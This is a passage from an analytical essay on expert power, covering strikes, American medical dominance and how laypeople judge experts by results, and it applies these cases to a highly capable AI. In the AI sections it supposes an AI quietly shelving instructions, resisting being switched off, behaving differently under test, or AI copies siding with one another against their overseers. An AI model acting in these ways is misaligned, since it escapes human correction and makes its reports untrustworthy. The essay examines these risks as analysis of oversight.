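The doctors had gained a year without any increase and a much smaller increase afterwards, but not the right to set the number. The dispute was still affecting patients in October 2026, when *Regional hospital crisis deepens in Korea as staffing shortages persist* (Lim, 2026) reported that hospitals outside the capital were struggling to restore services.

### Why the results differed

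| | US controllers | Saskatchewan doctors | South Korean trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refused | About 11,400 of 17,272 | Most doctors in the province | More than 10,000 trainees |
| Demand | Shorter week, separate pay scale | No compulsory public insurance | No increase of 2,000 students |
| Substitutes | Nearly 6,000 people and a written plan | British recruits, other outside doctors, strikers' emergency service | Senior, military and nursing staff; no new trainees |
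| Law | Strike illegal | No ban; possible damages | Threat to licences; court allowed the expansion |
| Public opinion | Blamed the union, by one account | Divided; support for doctors faded | Wanted more doctors |
| Length | Dismissed after two days | 23 days | More than a year and a half |
| Who gave way | The union, completely | Doctors on the principle, government on the terms | Government, then partly reversed |

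The side with better substitutes did better in each case. The best evidence comes from the air traffic controllers, because the profession challenged the same employer twice. In 1970, a little over 2,000 absent controllers nearly halted air traffic, while in 1981 more than five times as many cut capacity by a quarter at most. The main change on the government's side was that it had a plan it could carry out immediately.

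Law and public opinion seem to have mattered less than one might expect. The Korean government had the support of the Supreme Court and most of the public but still retreated, because a court ruling could not replace the missing doctors. The strikers' ability to work elsewhere probably mattered more. The FAA was nearly the only employer of civilian controllers in the country, so dismissed controllers lost their careers. A Saskatchewan doctor could move to another province, and Korean trainees already had medical licences they could use outside the big hospitals.

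None of the three groups asked for authority over anything far from its own work. Their demands concerned hours, pay, the terms of medical insurance, and the number of future colleagues. If power means overcoming resistance, the Korean doctors had real power over their government, but only on medical school places. Veblen's reason why engineers could not take over industry may also explain why doctors did not ask for more. They could close clinics by themselves, but to run a ministry they would have needed the obedience of officials and police officers who did not depend on them for a living.

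The Korean demand was less modest than it looks, though, because the number of medical students determines how hard doctors will be to replace in ten or fifteen years. A profession that can keep that number low also keeps the country dependent on its members.

Three famous strikes are weak evidence about experts in general. A government that expects to lose will often concede before anyone walks out, so the cases where dependence gives experts the most power may never become strikes. The three also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. For example, Yoon's fall might explain much of the Korean retreat, although the offer to freeze the intake came a month before he lost office. All the strikers needed an income, and the doctors also had patients they did not want to harm, so none of them could refuse to work indefinitely.

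### Would people keep a substitute for an AI?

A far more capable AI might never refuse openly, because it could quietly shelve an instruction as Frederick's officials did. If it did refuse, or if people wanted to switch it off, the outcome would depend heavily on who else could do its work.

The FAA had a reserve of controllers in 1981 because other jobs happened to require the same skills. Supervisors knew how to direct aircraft, and the armed forces had controllers for their own airfields. If an AI took over the towers, the supervision and the military airfields, all of these people would lose their jobs at about the same time, and their skills would fade.

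Something similar could begin in medicine as a sensible answer to shortages. In *Regional doctors should want to stay after mandatory service ends*, Kim argues that South Korea should rely more on AI and less on compulsory service. He cites a Swedish trial of 100,000 breast cancer screenings in which AI assistance raised detection by 29 per cent and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. A health ministry that feared another walkout would have good reason to welcome this. But hospitals with 44 per cent less reading to do need fewer radiologists and will probably train fewer. If AI later took over the rest, the ministry would depend on the AI instead of on doctors, and after a generation few people could read a scan without it.

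Rebuilding a profession is slow. Kim expects Korea's first new regional doctors to be licensed around 2033, six years after they enter medical school. Even a country with working medical schools has trouble catching up. In November, a parents' association quoted in *Expand Medical School Admissions Quotas While Ignoring Educational Responsibilities* (Jang, 2026) warned that regional schools may run short of teachers, lecture halls and cadavers in 2027, when two classes delayed by the dispute begin the main course together. A country that had closed its medical schools would first have to find people to train new teachers.

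A reserve can be less capable than the experts it replaces. The FAA's substitutes managed because airlines flew less, and people could likewise accept slower and poorer service while doing without an AI. That becomes harder once services rely on abilities no human has. If an AI routinely spaced aircraft more closely than any human controller safely could, a human team might cope only by grounding most flights.

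Another AI system might be a better substitute, if it were willing to replace the first. Human experts kept in reserve would not depend on either system's cooperation, but somebody would have to pay them for decades to practise work that an AI does better. Any company or government that stopped paying would save money at once and might not notice the loss for years.

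## How doctors gained power and lost part of it

Doctors in Saskatchewan and South Korea went on strike against particular policies. American doctors won far more than either group, without a major strike. Over several decades, they came to decide who could practise medicine, on what terms and largely at what price. This is the clearest case of experts gaining power over a society because it depended on them, so it casts doubt on the second step of the argument from experts, that experts have not gained the power to rule the people they serve.

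The sociologist Eliot Freidson described this control in two books published in 1970 and called it professional dominance. It is now usually called medical dominance, meaning the profession's control over its own work, other health workers, patients and health policy. Paul Starr, also a sociologist, wrote its best-known history, *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), whose subtitle includes the phrase "the rise of a sovereign profession".

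### How the profession rose

Around 1900 American doctors were in a weak position. Railway, mining and lumber companies kept thousands of them on the payroll or on retainer. Other firms, government departments and fraternal lodges invited doctors to bid for contracts, often for a fixed sum per member. *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* (Light and Levine, 1988) cites reports from various cities that a quarter to a third of the population got its care under such contracts. A lodge that disliked one doctor's price could hire another, so the lodge had more bargaining power than the doctor.

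Doctors began to change this by getting states to bring back licensing boards, which many states had abandoned in the nineteenth century. The boards based their examinations on the new laboratory science, and medical schools that could not afford to teach it went out of business.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national body of doctors, then acted directly against the weaker schools. It set up a council on medical education in 1904, and the council approved only 82 of the 160 schools it rated, according to *The Revisions of the First Autobiography of AT Still*, a study of the founder of osteopathy. In 1908 the council asked the Carnegie Foundation to do its own survey. *Rockefeller, the Flexner Report, and the American Medical Association* explains that the AMA could not sponsor the survey itself without seeming biased, and that both organisations already thought the country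 had too many doctors. The foundation hired Abraham Flexner, an unemployed schoolmaster with no medical training, who published his report in 1910.

About a third of American medical schools closed as a result of the Flexner report, according to *Expertise and the "new science" of eugenics*. All but two of the historically Black medical schools also closed after it, though *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* notes that they were already short of money and facilities. Flexner had good grounds for criticising many of the closed schools, which had taught badly. But the closures also meant fewer new doctors, so a patient or an employer who disliked one doctor's terms had fewer others to turn to. The Korean trainees of 2024 were also fighting over the number of future doctors.

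State and county medical societies meanwhile attacked the contracts, urging members not to bid against one another and threatening to expel those who did. Light and Levine report that employers gave up providing care themselves and agreed to help pay the bills of independent doctors. The societies also campaigned against free care from charitable dispensaries and public health departments. In effect, they were trying to turn competing doctors into a cartel, as in the worked example of Emerson's theory.

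Hospitals gave medical societies a way to discipline members. Religious orders, charities and local donors paid for many of the buildings, but doctors decided who could work in them and could refuse a doctor who was not in good standing with the local society. Surgeons had little work without a hospital, so expulsion from the society was a serious threat.

Doctors also gained the authority to direct and evaluate nurses, pharmacists and technicians, who had no formal right to evaluate doctors. Freidson thought this authority was what set medicine apart from other health occupations. From 1906 the AMA campaigned against patent medicines and tried to limit the market to drugs whose recipes it had seen, tested and approved.

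The last step was control over payment. During the Depression many patients could not pay their hospital bills, so hospitals looked for ways to collect money in advance. From the many existing plans, the American Hospital Association chose one that covered only hospital bills, did not compete with other plans and left doctors free to practise as they wished. This became Blue Cross, and doctors later founded Blue Shield to cover their own fees. Doctors and hospital administrators or trustees ran the Blue Cross plans, so the people who sent the bills also controlled the organisations that paid them. Organised medicine opposed broader kinds of prepaid care and helped defeat proposals for national health insurance.

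### Patients, payers and the state

Doctors had more power over some people than others. Patients mostly trusted their doctors, which gave doctors de facto authority. The profession exercised power in the strict sense when it took away something patients wanted. For example, a lodge member who was content with a cheap contract doctor could lose him because the county medical society had threatened to expel the doctor. Freidson also pointed out that doctors practised where they liked, which left millions of people with too little care and no way to make a doctor come.

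Payers had even less say. Light (2015) writes in *Alienation and Stress among Doctors* that doctors in this period could do whatever seemed best to them and had the power to set fees. Insurers founded by hospitals or doctors were unlikely to object.

Doctors had strong influence over the state but no secure hold on it. *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) describes Freidson's two-stage account of how a profession wins its independence. An occupation first shows that its work is reliable and valuable, and it can do most of this by itself, with schools, examinations and a code of ethics. The law then has to grant it the right to govern itself, which happens only if the public believes that it puts service first, whether or not it does. On Freidson's account, a profession never takes its autonomy by force, and the state can withdraw what it has granted.

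Doctors' influence proved limited in 1965, when Congress created Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Hospitals helped to write the bill, while the American Medical Association (AMA) fought it and lost. The Catholic Health Association's *Physicians, Payers, and Power* (1995) calls this the AMA's worst political miscalculation of the century. Congress still promised doctors generous payment.

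Freidson thought self-government was inherently flawed because nobody outside the profession could regulate it, and the profession could go easy on its own members. He believed doctors had come to deceive themselves about how objective their knowledge was and how well they policed one another. He blamed this on self-government rather than on the character of the people who became doctors.

### The buyers' revolt

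The arrangement was expensive. Light and Levine describe millions of unnecessary procedures, prescriptions, operations and hospital stays, which drove Congress and large employers to look for controls. In the 1970s payers began to take back some of the power, a change Light calls the buyers' revolt.

Blue Cross separated from the hospitals, and new laws allowed for health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide care to members for a fixed payment. Insurers and entrepreneurs led many HMOs. Employers cut benefits, demanded data on doctors' performance and moved their workers to cheaper plans.

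Insurers also began to require approval before they would pay for certain treatments. A doctor can still recommend an operation and the patient can consent to it, but if the patient cannot afford it without insurance, the insurer's decision usually determines whether it happens. Navarro (1988), in *Professional Dominance or Proletarianization?*, quotes an orthopaedic surgeon who complained of "cookbook criteria created by people who are not doctors".

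The surgeon was only partly right, because payers could not have judged doctors' decisions without help from other doctors. The Catholic Health Association's analysis points out that doctors advised the insurers, took part in measuring quality, and owned or invested in HMOs and in the firms that reviewed other doctors' treatment. Payers also used computers to compare doctors' habits, so even without knowing any surgery they could spot a doctor who operated far more often than his colleagues.

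Insurers also controlled prices by sending their members to doctors who accepted lower fees, sometimes 25, 50 or even 75 per cent below the usual rate. Doctors accepted because scarcity no longer protected them. The Catholic Health Association's analysis put the surplus of doctors at perhaps 40 per cent. The federal government has paid for Medicare patients under a national fee schedule since 1992. The AMA calculates that this payment fell by 33 per cent between 2001 and 2025 after adjusting for the cost of running a practice. The AMA uses the figure to argue for higher fees, but it is not disputed that the government sets the price.

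Courts removed another protection by applying competition law to the professions. In a case brought by chiropractors, who treat patients mainly by manipulating the spine, a federal court found that the AMA and its members had conspired to eliminate chiropractic as a profession. Hafferty (1988), in *Theories at the Crossroads*, notes that the campaign had failed, since chiropractic kept growing throughout it. But the same court accepted that doctors should remain in charge of patient care in acute hospitals.

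### From owners to employees

Many doctors have since given up ownership of their practices. The AMA has surveyed practice ownership since 2012, and *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before* (Garvey, 2025) reports the 2024 results. The survey covers 5,000 doctors who have finished their training, see patients for at least 20 hours a week and do not work for the federal government.

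| Share of US doctors | 2012 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| In private practice | 60.1% | 42.2% |
| In a hospital-owned practice | 23.4% | 34.5% |
| Employed by or contracted to a hospital directly | 5.6% | 12.2% |
| In a practice of 10 doctors or fewer | 61.4% | 47.4% |
| In a practice of 50 doctors or more | 12.2% | 18.3% |

Private-equity firms, which buy businesses to sell them later at a profit, owned the practices of another 6.5 per cent of doctors in 2024, up from 4.5 per cent two years earlier. The decline of private practice has varied by specialty. Seven in ten ophthalmologists were still in private practice, compared with roughly four in ten family doctors.

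The most common reason doctors gave for selling a practice was to negotiate higher rates with payers, which 70.8 per cent of those asked called important or very important. Nearly two-thirds cited the need for costly equipment and other resources, and almost as many cited the burden of payers' rules. The first reason fits Emerson's account. Payers had become large, so doctors joined larger organisations to bargain with them. But the owners of these organisations were usually not practising doctors, and the doctors who joined gave up control of their workplaces for a stronger position against insurers.

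Employed doctors may still decide how to treat their patients, so these figures measure the loss of ownership better than the loss of clinical control. *Physicians' Perspectives Regarding Private Equity Transactions in Outpatient Health Care*, a review of doctors' views on such sales, cites a survey of 137 trainee dermatologists in the United States in which 81 per cent were worried about their autonomy. These doctors had barely started work, and their worry was about the future. Stronger evidence comes from India, where *The impacts of corporatisation of healthcare on medical practice and professionals* found that doctors with smaller stakes in their workplaces had less autonomy. Some said that employers' targets influenced their clinical decisions.

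### What patients gained

Patients have also gained some power, mainly through the law of informed consent. American courts had long held that a doctor may not operate without the patient's permission. From the 1950s they increasingly required the doctor to explain the risks and alternatives first, and in 1972 a federal appeals court held in *Canterbury v. Spence* that doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. Patients already had formal authority over their own bodies, and the new rule made it more useful by giving them information on which to base a refusal.

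Public attitudes changed as well. In a 1976 survey by the sociologists Marie Haug and Bebe Lavin, a sizeable minority of people said they were willing to challenge a doctor's authority. Navarro cites polls in which public confidence in medicine fell from 73 per cent in the mid-1960s to 39 per cent in 1985. Freidson replied that confidence in other prestigious groups had fallen about as far. If so, the decline was mostly part of a general loss of confidence in such groups.

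But insurers and hospital owners gained much more than patients did. Informed consent lets a patient choose among the treatments that his doctor offers and his insurer will pay for, but he has little influence over what those are. Light explains that patients are weak buyers because they seldom shop for care, have poor information, and often cannot tell until later what they need or what it will cost. In an analysis written when managed care was spreading fast, the Catholic Health Association asked whether Americans had wanted this outcome. Under a fixed payment per member, a doctor earned more by doing less, and payers might well look for the cheapest care instead of the best.

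Light is more positive about the results. He argues that when doctors were more independent, quality varied widely and there was a great deal of overtreatment. He also argues that doctors have achieved better outcomes since becoming more accountable, though many are unhappier. Some of that improvement must come from better drugs and techniques, which would have arrived under either system.

### Did the profession really lose?

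Since the 1970s, sociologists have argued about how much of doctors' dominance has been lost. In 1973 Haug predicted "deprofessionalisation", in which professions would lose their monopoly of knowledge, the public's faith in their good intentions and their authority over clients. She expected computers to make medical knowledge easier to get, and better-educated patients to find it less mysterious. As medicine split into specialties, doctors would also have to rely more on one another and on outside experts such as engineers.

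John McKinlay and Joan Arches argued in 1985 that doctors were becoming more like factory workers, a process they called proletarianisation. Nineteenth-century craftsmen had lost control of their work when they came to depend on other people's machines. Doctors now similarly depended on hospitals for equipment and worked under rules that administrators wrote, and they became easier to replace as their numbers grew.

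Doctors' gradual shift into employment since 2012 fits McKinlay and Arches's forecast, but the word "proletarian" does not fit doctors. Navarro points out that proletarians, as most Marxists use the term, are supervised manual workers with no credentials and no authority over others. Wolinsky adds that doctors' average income rose even after inflation, from $41,800 in 1970 to $119,500 in 1986. Consumer prices rose about 2.8-fold in those years, so the real gain was only around one per cent, but doctors still earned far more than factory workers.

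Freidson accepted many of his critics' facts but denied that they showed the profession had lost its dominance. Patients knew more, he said, but medical knowledge grew at least as fast, so the gap remained. He argued that doctors decided what went into the computers and were best able to interpret what came out. Individual doctors now had to take more orders, but from other doctors. Hafferty observes that the critics were often describing what was happening to individual practitioners, while Freidson was defending the position of the profession as a whole.

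Freidson's claim can be tested by looking at the doctors who, he says, give the orders. A doctor who becomes a hospital manager may stop being a colleague to the people she supervises. Wolinsky suggests that the profession would lose control to a new group if such managers, as a class, permanently stopped practising medicine, but he thought this unlikely because they usually rise through the ranks. Freidson saw a risk that ordinary doctors would stop regarding them as real doctors. Haug (1988) re-examined her own thesis and found too little evidence to keep or reject it.

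Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask what doctors had power over. Freidson is largely right that doctors have kept their power over medical knowledge and other health workers. No rival occupation has taken over diagnosis, and insurers that overrule a doctor generally need another doctor to justify it. McKinlay and Arches are right that doctors have lost control over the money and the workplace.

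Navarro rejects the premise, shared by both sides, that doctors once dominated American medicine. He argues that corporations and the wealthy classes behind them always had more power. Other countries with equally strong medical associations adopted national health programmes, so he concludes that the AMA cannot be the main reason the United States did not. He thinks the reason is that Americans lacked a mass labour movement. The Saskatchewan strike supports him to some extent, since organised doctors there could not defeat a government that had won an election on its insurance plan. The contracts of the early 1900s are harder for his theory to explain, because cheap contract care suited employers and doctors still got them to give it up. Navarro could answer that employers gave way because they had little at stake.

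Light's own theory explains the reversal best. He treats medicine as a field of countervailing powers, in which the profession, patients, payers and the state each try to shape the system, and when one side dominates, its excesses provoke the others. American doctors helped create the forces that later confined them. They kept state agencies and commercial middlemen out of medical practice, while companies grew rich in the protected markets for drugs, devices and insurance and came to influence what doctors prescribed. Doctors also passed every cost on to payers, which gave payers a strong reason to organise.

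In an article on the British health service, Light suggested that even market competition might be only "a phase in the historical process of rebalancing relations" between these groups. However, the theory predicts a reaction but not its timing or strength, so almost any history can be made to fit it.

### Britain

The British state never gave doctors as much power. Larkin (1988) argues in *Medical Dominance in Britain* that the state both built up and limited the profession's power. The Medical Act of 1858 protected the title of registered practitioner but did not stop anyone else from treating the sick. Doctors came closer to a monopoly in the twentieth century, as the government paid for more care and gave its jobs only to registered practitioners. Herbalists in 1923 and osteopaths in 1933 asked for registration and were turned down. Patients could still visit them but needed a registered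 doctor's sick note to claim insurance benefits.

The state stopped supporting doctors when their claims conflicted with its own needs. The profession wanted a monopoly on testing eyesight, but too few doctors were competent to do the work, and in 1936 the government recognised a council for opticians. In the same year the British Medical Association (BMA) set up its own board to register physiotherapists, technicians and similar workers. The BMA's nominees had a permanent majority, and members had to work under a doctor's direction. Many workers refused to join. In the 1940s the BMA asked the government to give the board legal powers over everyone in these occupations, but the government declined because the new National Health Service would need the workers' cooperation. Over the BMA's objections, Parliament registered opticians in 1958 and eight more professions in 1960. Doctors had seats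 on the new boards but could not control them.

From the 1980s the government also appointed general managers to run health authorities. Larkin warns against taking this as the end of medical authority, because managers cannot treat patients and nearly all treatment still depends on a doctor to coordinate it. He also thinks doctors kept their leading place partly because the state refused them full control, which made their quarrels with other occupations easier to settle.

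The British case suggests that it is easier to deny experts power than to take it back. Opticians and physiotherapists could develop their own standards because the government had not put them under the BMA. American payers had to spend years undoing an arrangement doctors had already built.

### Would the same forces work against an AI?

This history partly supports the argument from experts. Doctors gained real power because other people depended on them, but that power stayed mostly within medicine, and outsiders who knew much less about medicine later took part of it away. Defenders of the argument can say that people who came to depend on a far more capable AI could likewise take back power if it gained too much. Whether that is right depends on what payers and governments had that let them succeed against doctors.

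Insurers had the money, and doctors needed an income. An AI might not need an income, but a company that ran it would, and customers could put pressure on that company for as long as it controlled the AI. But insurers won discounts of 50 per cent because they could send their members elsewhere. A hospital system with no other way to diagnose its patients could not credibly threaten to stop paying.

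Payers were also large and well organised. A buyer can have this advantage without matching the expert's ability, so a government buying AI services for a whole country would still have it. But the doctors were organised too, and the payers succeeded partly because the doctors did not stay united. A doctor who reviewed his colleagues' treatment for an insurer earned a salary and kept his own career, even if the AMA disapproved. Copies of one AI system might have no separate careers or interests that a buyer could appeal to.

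Payers knew little about medicine, but they could hire doctors to check other doctors, because thousands of people had the same skills. This is the advantage they would most clearly lack with a far more capable AI, since by definition no human could review its work in this way. They could ask another AI system, if they had good reason to think it would not side with the first. Comparing habits would also become harder. It worked with doctors because they differed, so a surgeon who operated too often stood out. If one AI system made every recommendation, there might be no differences to notice.

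Governments could change the law because doctors did not run the legislature, the courts or the police, which relied on them for little besides medical advice. Some of the evidence against doctors also came from outside the profession. According to the Catholic Health Association's analysis, health services research, a new discipline, revealed how wasteful the system was. If legislators, judges and researchers all relied on the same AI, they would be asking it for advice on whether to limit it.

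American payers revolted because doctors had become expensive. They had lost control over care as their bills rose, but people noticed the bills. A capable AI would probably make medicine much cheaper, and an insurer whose costs had fallen by half would have little reason to ask who now decided what care people received.

The revolt was also slow to start, beginning about sixty years after Flexner's report. The delay did harm, but the revolt did not come too late, because doctors, unlike an AI, could not use the time to become indispensable in other fields.

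Even a successful revolt might leave ordinary people where American patients ended up, with a company or a government department making the decisions instead of the expert. Patients gained the least because they were scattered and could not judge what they were buying, and people who relied on an AI would also be scattered and unable to judge it.

The British method of refusing control in advance looks more promising, because it does not require anyone to outwit the expert later. A government could decline to let an AI system decide who else may practise medicine, just as Britain declined to give the BMA authority over physiotherapists. The AMA has its own version of the idea. It headlined a report from its 2026 interim meeting "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". Refusing to license AI would protect doctors' incomes, which is a reason to be wary of the rule. It would also keep a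 human between the AI and the patient, though that would help little if the doctor approved whatever the AI recommended.

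## Judging experts by their results

Laypeople can keep some control over work they don't understand by judging only its results. Insurers who knew no surgery could still count operations. Most airline passengers can't tell whether a pilot handled a landing well, but they can see whether the plane arrived.

### Pilots and engineers

Judging experts by their results works unusually well in flying. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, and it often comes soon after the mistake that caused it. The pilot is on board, so she has a reason to take care even when nobody is watching. That reason can fail if a pilot wants to die, though very few do. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew into a mountainside in the French Alps with 149 other people on board.

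Airliners also carry recorders that help investigators find out what went wrong. On 12 February 2009 a regional airliner approaching Buffalo, New York, slowed until its control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift. The right response is to lower the nose and gain speed. The captain instead pulled the nose up, and the plane fell onto a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last minutes from the recorders and named the captain's response as the probable cause.

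The victims' families lobbied Congress, which in 2010 ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to tighten its rules. Since 2013 a new co-pilot on an American airliner has generally needed 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. The agency also made airlines train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall.

The families could tell that something had gone badly wrong without understanding stalls, but finding the cause took experts. The 1,500-hour rule, the best known of the changes, is a poor remedy for this crash because both pilots had flown well over 1,500 hours. The stall training addresses the investigators' findings much better. So the public can notice a failure and insist on a remedy, but choosing the right one usually takes review by other experts.

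Engineers seldom share the risks of the people who use their bridges, and a flaw may take decades to appear. People can still judge engineers by their results, though more slowly. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate wind in 1940, four months after it opened, and designers of long suspension bridges have since tested models in wind tunnels.

### When the result does not show the quality

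Clients can learn very little from some results. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence good for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine by drinking it, but a car owner whose mechanic has replaced the brake shoes may never learn whether the old ones were worn. Winand Emons points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as shoes changed on time, and that a patient whose healthy appendix was removed feels as well as one who needed the operation. A bad result can also mislead clients about the expert's work, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

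A mechanic can cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for work he has not done, but only doing too little leaves the car broken. People who judge by results are therefore more likely to catch an expert who neglects them than one who sells them things they do not need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry about having been cheated after they have paid the bill.

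### A market for treatments in the laboratory

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) built such a market with 936 students, in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each of 16 rounds, every buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller who treated him learned which. One treatment cost the seller 2 points and cured only minor problems. The other cost 6 points and cured both kinds. A cure was worth 10 points to the buyer, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6.

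In theory this market should collapse. A selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges her higher price. The buyer then has an even chance of a cure, which is worth 5 to him on average. The most he will pay is 3, the highest whole-number price that leaves him better off than staying out. At that price the seller earns 1 after costs, less than the 1.6 she would get by not trading.

Dulleck and colleagues tried two remedies. Under liability, sellers had to give a treatment that cured the problem. Under verifiability, sellers had to charge for the treatment they gave, although buyers still did not know whether they had needed it. In theory, either rule would make the market work perfectly. Verifiability should work because sellers would attract buyers with prices such as 6 and 10 for the two treatments, which earn a profit of 4 either way and so leave sellers no reason to give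 the wrong one.

The researchers also varied whether buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before and whether they could choose among sellers. The table gives efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

| Rule for sellers | No choice, sellers anonymous | No choice, sellers recognisable | Choice of seller, sellers anonymous | Choice of seller, sellers recognisable |
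|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Both | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made nearly all the difference. In the simplest version of the market, which had no liability, sellers gave the cheap treatment to more than half of the buyers with serious problems. Verifiability failed because sellers hardly ever set the prices that theory predicted. The prices they chose most often were 6 and 8, which earned them 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the costly one.

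Letting buyers recognise sellers helped a little when there were no rules. Trade rose from 45 to 63 per cent of possible deals and sellers padded fewer bills, but they undertreated as often as before. Letting buyers choose their seller increased trade without improving treatment, probably because it pushed prices too low. When there were no rules, buyers who could choose paid less than 6 on average, so a seller who gave the costly treatment would usually have lost money. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, likewise found more fraud in their experiment when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed.

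About a quarter of the sellers in the simplest market gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although they would have earned more by cheating. The success of liability may not fully carry over outside the experiment, because the experimenters made insufficient treatment impossible, whereas a court first has to find out that it happened.

### Dentists and doctors' babies

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, looked for the same problem among practising professionals. They sent one patient, with the same X-ray each time, to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had slight decay in the enamel of a tooth, which did not need a filling according to Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty of the dentists (28 per cent) recommended fillings anyway. Each proposed between one and six fillings, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together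 they named 13 different teeth.

Some of those dentists may have made honest mistakes, but money seems to have played a part, since dentists with shorter waits for an appointment were more likely to recommend needless treatment. Each extra day of waiting lowered the chance of such a recommendation by more than one percentage point. In the version published in 2020, Gottschalk and colleagues found no significant effect from the number of dentists nearby or from the patient mentioning that he had sent his X-ray to an internet service for a diagnosis.

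An earlier experiment in Chinese hospitals, which Gottschalk and colleagues describe, had a more encouraging result. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to test patients with flu-like complaints in 64 per cent of cases, but in 39 per cent when the patients showed that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics. These patients needed to know only one general fact about flu, whereas the Swiss patient would have had to read his own X-ray.

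Patients who can judge a doctor's advice get different treatment. Most American obstetricians earn several hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, and a mother with a healthy baby cannot easily tell whether she needed the operation. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, used records of first births in California from 1996 to 2005 to compare mothers who were doctors with other mothers from educated families. After adjusting for age, health and other factors, they found that the doctors' caesarean rate was 2.14 percentage points lower, or about 7 per cent. The whole difference came from operations that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun, when guidelines are often ambiguous and there is no time for a second opinion.

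Johnson and Rehavi also looked at hospitals owned by health maintenance organisations, where a caesarean added to the hospital's costs instead of its income. Most mothers had fewer caesareans there, but mothers who were doctors had the same risk-adjusted rate in both kinds of hospital. The doctors and their babies also had fewer complications, so the extra operations on other mothers were probably not a useful precaution. Doctors differ from other patients in many ways, and about a fifth of the gap in caesarean rates arose because they went to different hospitals or obstetricians. But the pattern across hospitals is hard to explain unless doctors were protected by their medical knowledge, which let them check the obstetrician's judgment themselves.

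### What reputation needs

Most patients have no such knowledge and rely on a doctor's reputation. Reputation gives an expert a selfish reason to be honest when the business she would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is more than she gains by cheating. Suppose a needless filling earns a dentist 300 francs and losing the patient would cost her 3,000. She earns more by being honest only if the patient has a better than one-in-ten chance of finding out, and patients almost never find out that a filling was needless.

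The client must also be able to trace a bad outcome to the right person. That is easy with a lone mechanic, but harder when a patient dies after being treated by a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a dozen nurses.

Finally, the expert must deal with clients again and care about that future business. In their study of car repairs, Rasch and Waibel found that garages had a stronger incentive to overcharge when they cared little about reputation or were in financial trouble. In theory, if everyone knows which deal is the last, a selfish seller will cheat in it because she has no later business to lose. Buyers expect this, so behaving well in the deal before wins her nothing, and she may as well cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, so Dulleck and colleagues predicted that recognisable sellers would behave no better than anonymous ones, though real sellers behaved a little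 better than predicted.

### Publishing surgeons' scores

Strangers can learn from public records what a reputation normally takes years to spread. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, and in 1992 it added the rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, explain why such scores might lead surgeons to avoid very sick patients. The states adjusted the scores for how ill patients were, but a surgeon sees signs of danger that no database records. Weaker surgeons also have more reason to avoid the sickest patients, because they may do nearly as well as the best surgeons on healthy patients but much worse on very sick ones. And a cautious surgeon will fear a run of bad luck. If an average surgeon operates on 100 patients a year, each with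 a 3 per cent chance of dying, there is about one chance in twelve that six or more will die, which would make her look at least twice as dangerous as she is.

In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier patients because of the scores. Earlier research on New York had found dramatic improvements in care, but it counted only patients who had the operation, so a surgeon could improve the results by turning away the sickest patients, without saving anyone.

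Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons have little influence over who reaches hospital with one. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994. After the two states published the scores, surgeons there did more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. Costs rose, and sicker patients in particular fared worse. One benefit was that more sick patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, as NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the scores did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

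Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) reports that surgeons improved the quality of their care and avoided hard cases only when their scores were public.

### Which of an AI's results could people judge?

A far more capable AI would pass some of these tests easily. People can tell whether the lights stay on, whether yesterday's weather forecast came true and whether a new bridge carries its load. They can also check some credence goods by comparing large groups. One patient cannot tell whether a drug helped him, but a randomised trial can show whether it helps patients in general, even if nobody understands how the drug works. Such a trial could also test an AI's medical advice, provided people could trust the records and the AI did not behave differently during the trial.

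A school curriculum or a pension scheme may take decades to show its quality, and by then other causes will also have affected the result. Some decisions are made only once, so their results can't be compared with those of an alternative. For example, a government that lets an AI run its armed forces in a war cannot fight the same war again without it.

Even when results arrive quickly, people may judge them badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them 20 per cent of their time. The tools have since improved, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the mistake still matters because the programmers knew the work well and were judging their own time.

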